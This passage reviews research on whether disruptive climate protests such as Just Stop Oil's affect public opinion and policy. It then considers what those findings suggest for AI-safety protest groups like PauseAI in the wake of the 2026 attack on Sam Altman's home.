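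The survey can't separate the effect of the blockade from that of the UN climate summit COP27, which ran from 6 to 18 November. Everyone in the sample lived through both events, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Social Change Lab itself thinks COP27 was the main reason for the increased support for climate policies.

Comparing people whose awareness rose by different amounts only partly rules out other explanations. Someone who followed a lot of climate news that fortnight would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth for unrelated reasons. Social Change Lab replies that awareness was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies, which suggests the protests had a separate effect. This is a fair point, but news about a summit could improve an established campaign group's image without changing anyone's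 views on oil licences.

The awareness scores are also unreliable. After the blockade, 92% of respondents claimed to have heard of Just Stop Oil, but Social Change Lab said in a reply to a reader that around 60% had also claimed to know an organisation that didn't exist.

*Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports three earlier surveys by Social Change Lab, of about 2,000 people each, around Just Stop Oil's blockades of oil depots in April 2022. Afterwards, 56% of respondents opposed the protests and 18% supported them, but average support for the group's goals rose only from 4.61 to 4.67. The last survey took place less than three weeks after the protests began, so it would have missed a slower backlash.

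### Experiments on disruptive tactics

Experiments control for other influences on opinion by randomly assigning which protest each participant reads about. But participants read one short, neutral description, while the public sees months of headlines, many of them hostile.

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) report six experiments on movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. The tactics included blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six, people supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics. In five, they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their earlier views. Yet in a pilot study of 121 activists, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, most were willing to consider extreme protest and believed it would win support.

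Two of the same researchers then tested how one group's radical tactics affect support for another group in the same movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 participants, who each read about two invented organisations in turn. The first either held marches and teach-ins or used radical tactics, which in the climate experiment meant damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. The second was always the same peaceful group.

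| Average support for the peaceful group | Other group moderate | Other group radical | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights experiment | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Climate experiment (different scale) | 69.31 | 73.15 | 0.14 |

An effect of 0.14 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the radical group by 0.95 points, about four times what the peaceful group gained. Radical aims, unlike radical tactics, did not significantly change support for the peaceful group. The tactics also did not affect support for climate policies in general.

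Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, tested obstruction alone in an experiment whose hypotheses and methods they published before collecting data. They showed each of 1,698 people in Germany one of three news stories about climate activists near the transport ministry in Berlin. The activists demonstrated in a park, blocked the street beside it, or blocked the street and were attacked by drivers. On an 11-point scale, support for their actions averaged 8.0 for the park demonstration, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade where drivers attacked. Support for their demands and feelings towards Fridays for Future, a more moderate climate movement, were about the same in all three groups.

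The third story matters because public opinion may turn in protesters' favour when the authorities violently repress them, as Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same* explains. Joly and colleagues found no such sympathy when drivers were violent, although they kept the violence in the story mild for ethical reasons. Their sample was also two-thirds male and more left-wing than the country's population.

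Nylund and colleagues (2025) compared a peaceful rally with a blockade in which activists also spray-painted the property. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that they ran one experiment with 178 Australian psychology students and another with 511 people in the UK. In both, participants thought less of the activists who staged the blockade. In the British experiment, reading about the blockade also made people more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it. It made no difference whether the activists targeted a fossil fuel company or a shopping centre.

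| Experiments | Group using the tactics | Other groups in the movement | The cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Less support | Not reported | Less support in five of six |
| Simpson and colleagues | Less support | Slightly more support | No change |
| Joly and colleagues | Less support for its actions | No change | No change |
| Nylund and colleagues | Less support | No loss of support | More concern in the British sample |

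### Why the results differ

In the experiments, disruptive tactics consistently made people think less of the protesters who used them. The results were mixed on whether moderate groups benefited and whether the cause suffered.

Simpson's and Joly's results on moderate groups may conflict less than they appear to. In Joly and colleagues' experiment, about 566 people read each story. With their correction for comparing three groups, an experiment of that size would miss an effect of 0.14 standard deviations about half the time. Their null result therefore rules out a large radical flank effect, but not one as small as Simpson and colleagues found.

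Prior awareness could also explain part of the difference. German participants already had opinions about climate activists, who had been in the news for months. Of those who read about the lawful demonstration in the park, 23% later recalled that the activists had blocked a street. Simpson and colleagues used invented groups, so participants could judge them only by what they had just read. The researchers acknowledge that describing two groups in quick succession makes participants more likely to contrast them. The radical group in their study was also more violent than activists sitting in a road, which would make a peaceful group look better by comparison.

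Violence is a weaker explanation for why the studies disagree about support for the cause. The stone-throwers in Simpson's climate experiment were at least as extreme as activists who block highways, yet support for climate policies didn't fall. One possible reason is that participants had also read about a peaceful group with similar aims, which may have reminded them that the cause had reasonable supporters. Another, which Nylund suggests, is that climate change is so widely accepted as a problem that disliking some activists no longer affects people's views of it. Feinberg and colleagues studied a wider range of movements, some with much less public support.

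The studies also measured different things, so Nylund's finding about concern and the absence of a link to policy support in the M25 survey could both be correct. A dramatic protest might make people more worried about climate change without persuading them that a ban on oil licences is the right response.

### From public opinion to policy

Social Change Lab cites a review by the sociologist Paul Burstein, which found that public opinion played a significant role in 75% of cases of policy change. This supports the general claim that public opinion affects policy. It doesn't show that a shift of two or three percentage points is enough to change policy, or that protest caused the shifts that affected policy.

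Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, examine both steps. The Labour government nominally met the campaign's demand by adopting a ban on new North Sea licences, and in March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its disruptive protests because it had achieved that demand.

But public opinion does not seem to have produced the ban. In YouGov's polls, more people supported than opposed a ban in May 2023, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. By February 2025 opinion had roughly returned to its May 2023 level. The swing came mostly from Conservative voters while Conservative ministers were attacking the ban, so Berglund and colleagues attribute the swing to the ministers rather than the protesters. These polls can't rule out an earlier rise in support, although Social Change Lab found none in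 April 2022.

In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, which was not nationally representative, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Only about 14% of the newspaper articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences, the subject of that demand.

The protests may have influenced policy in another way, by making politicians talk about licences. The number of newspaper articles on the subject rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a rise in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Both main parties took public positions. Berglund and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, and that it is impossible to say whether any party would have decided differently without the campaign. (Two of the three have belonged to other climate groups that practise civil disobedience, which they disclose.)

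The evidence of a policy response directed at the protesters is clearer. The Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil to justify new anti-protest laws, and police used the powers mainly against the group. In the researchers' 2023 survey, only 29% of the public favoured prison for non-violent but disruptive protest such as blocking a road. When a 2024 poll asked about the long sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists, a majority approved. The questions differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that harsh penalties can be easier to defend when they fall on an unpopular group.

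### What this implies for protest about AI

A limited search found no poll or experiment on how protest about AI affects public opinion, and none that measured the effect of the April 2026 attack on Altman's home. The available polls measure attitudes toward AI itself. A September 2026 poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), over 90% think guardrails for AI are at least somewhat important. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* cites a Gallup survey in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31%. Gallup released the survey in March, before the attack, so the attack can't explain that rise.

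Researchers could fill the gap cheaply by randomly assigning people to read about a lawful march or a blockade at an AI company, then asking about PauseAI and about particular safety rules. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found, each group would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.14² = 800 people.

Until someone runs such an experiment, the climate results are only a rough guide, partly because nearly everyone in Britain claimed to have heard of Just Stop Oil, while the AI protest groups are small and new. A blockade by Stop AI can't make PauseAI look moderate to someone who has heard of neither group.

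Opinions about AI are probably also less settled. In *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026), Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam described AI as an issue that people don't understand and are "just diffusely afraid of". If Nylund is right that long familiarity protects the climate cause from its least popular activists, a campaign for AI safety rules would have less protection. But protest could also do more to introduce people to the subject.

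The attack on Altman's home was more extreme than the tactics in the climate studies, and the groups involved were harder to tell apart. Simpson's participants read about two separate organisations, one of which was clearly peaceful. The suspect in the firebombing had posted in PauseAI's forum, which made it easier for the public to blame the moderates for the attack, but no available poll shows whether people did.

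Turning public support into policy may be the harder step for AI campaigners. Large majorities already say they want guardrails, so a lack of public agreement is probably not what keeps legislators from acting. Protest might help more by making AI safety an issue politicians have to take a position on, as Just Stop Oil may have done with oil licences. None of these studies tested whether shifts in public opinion lead companies to change their own policies without a law.
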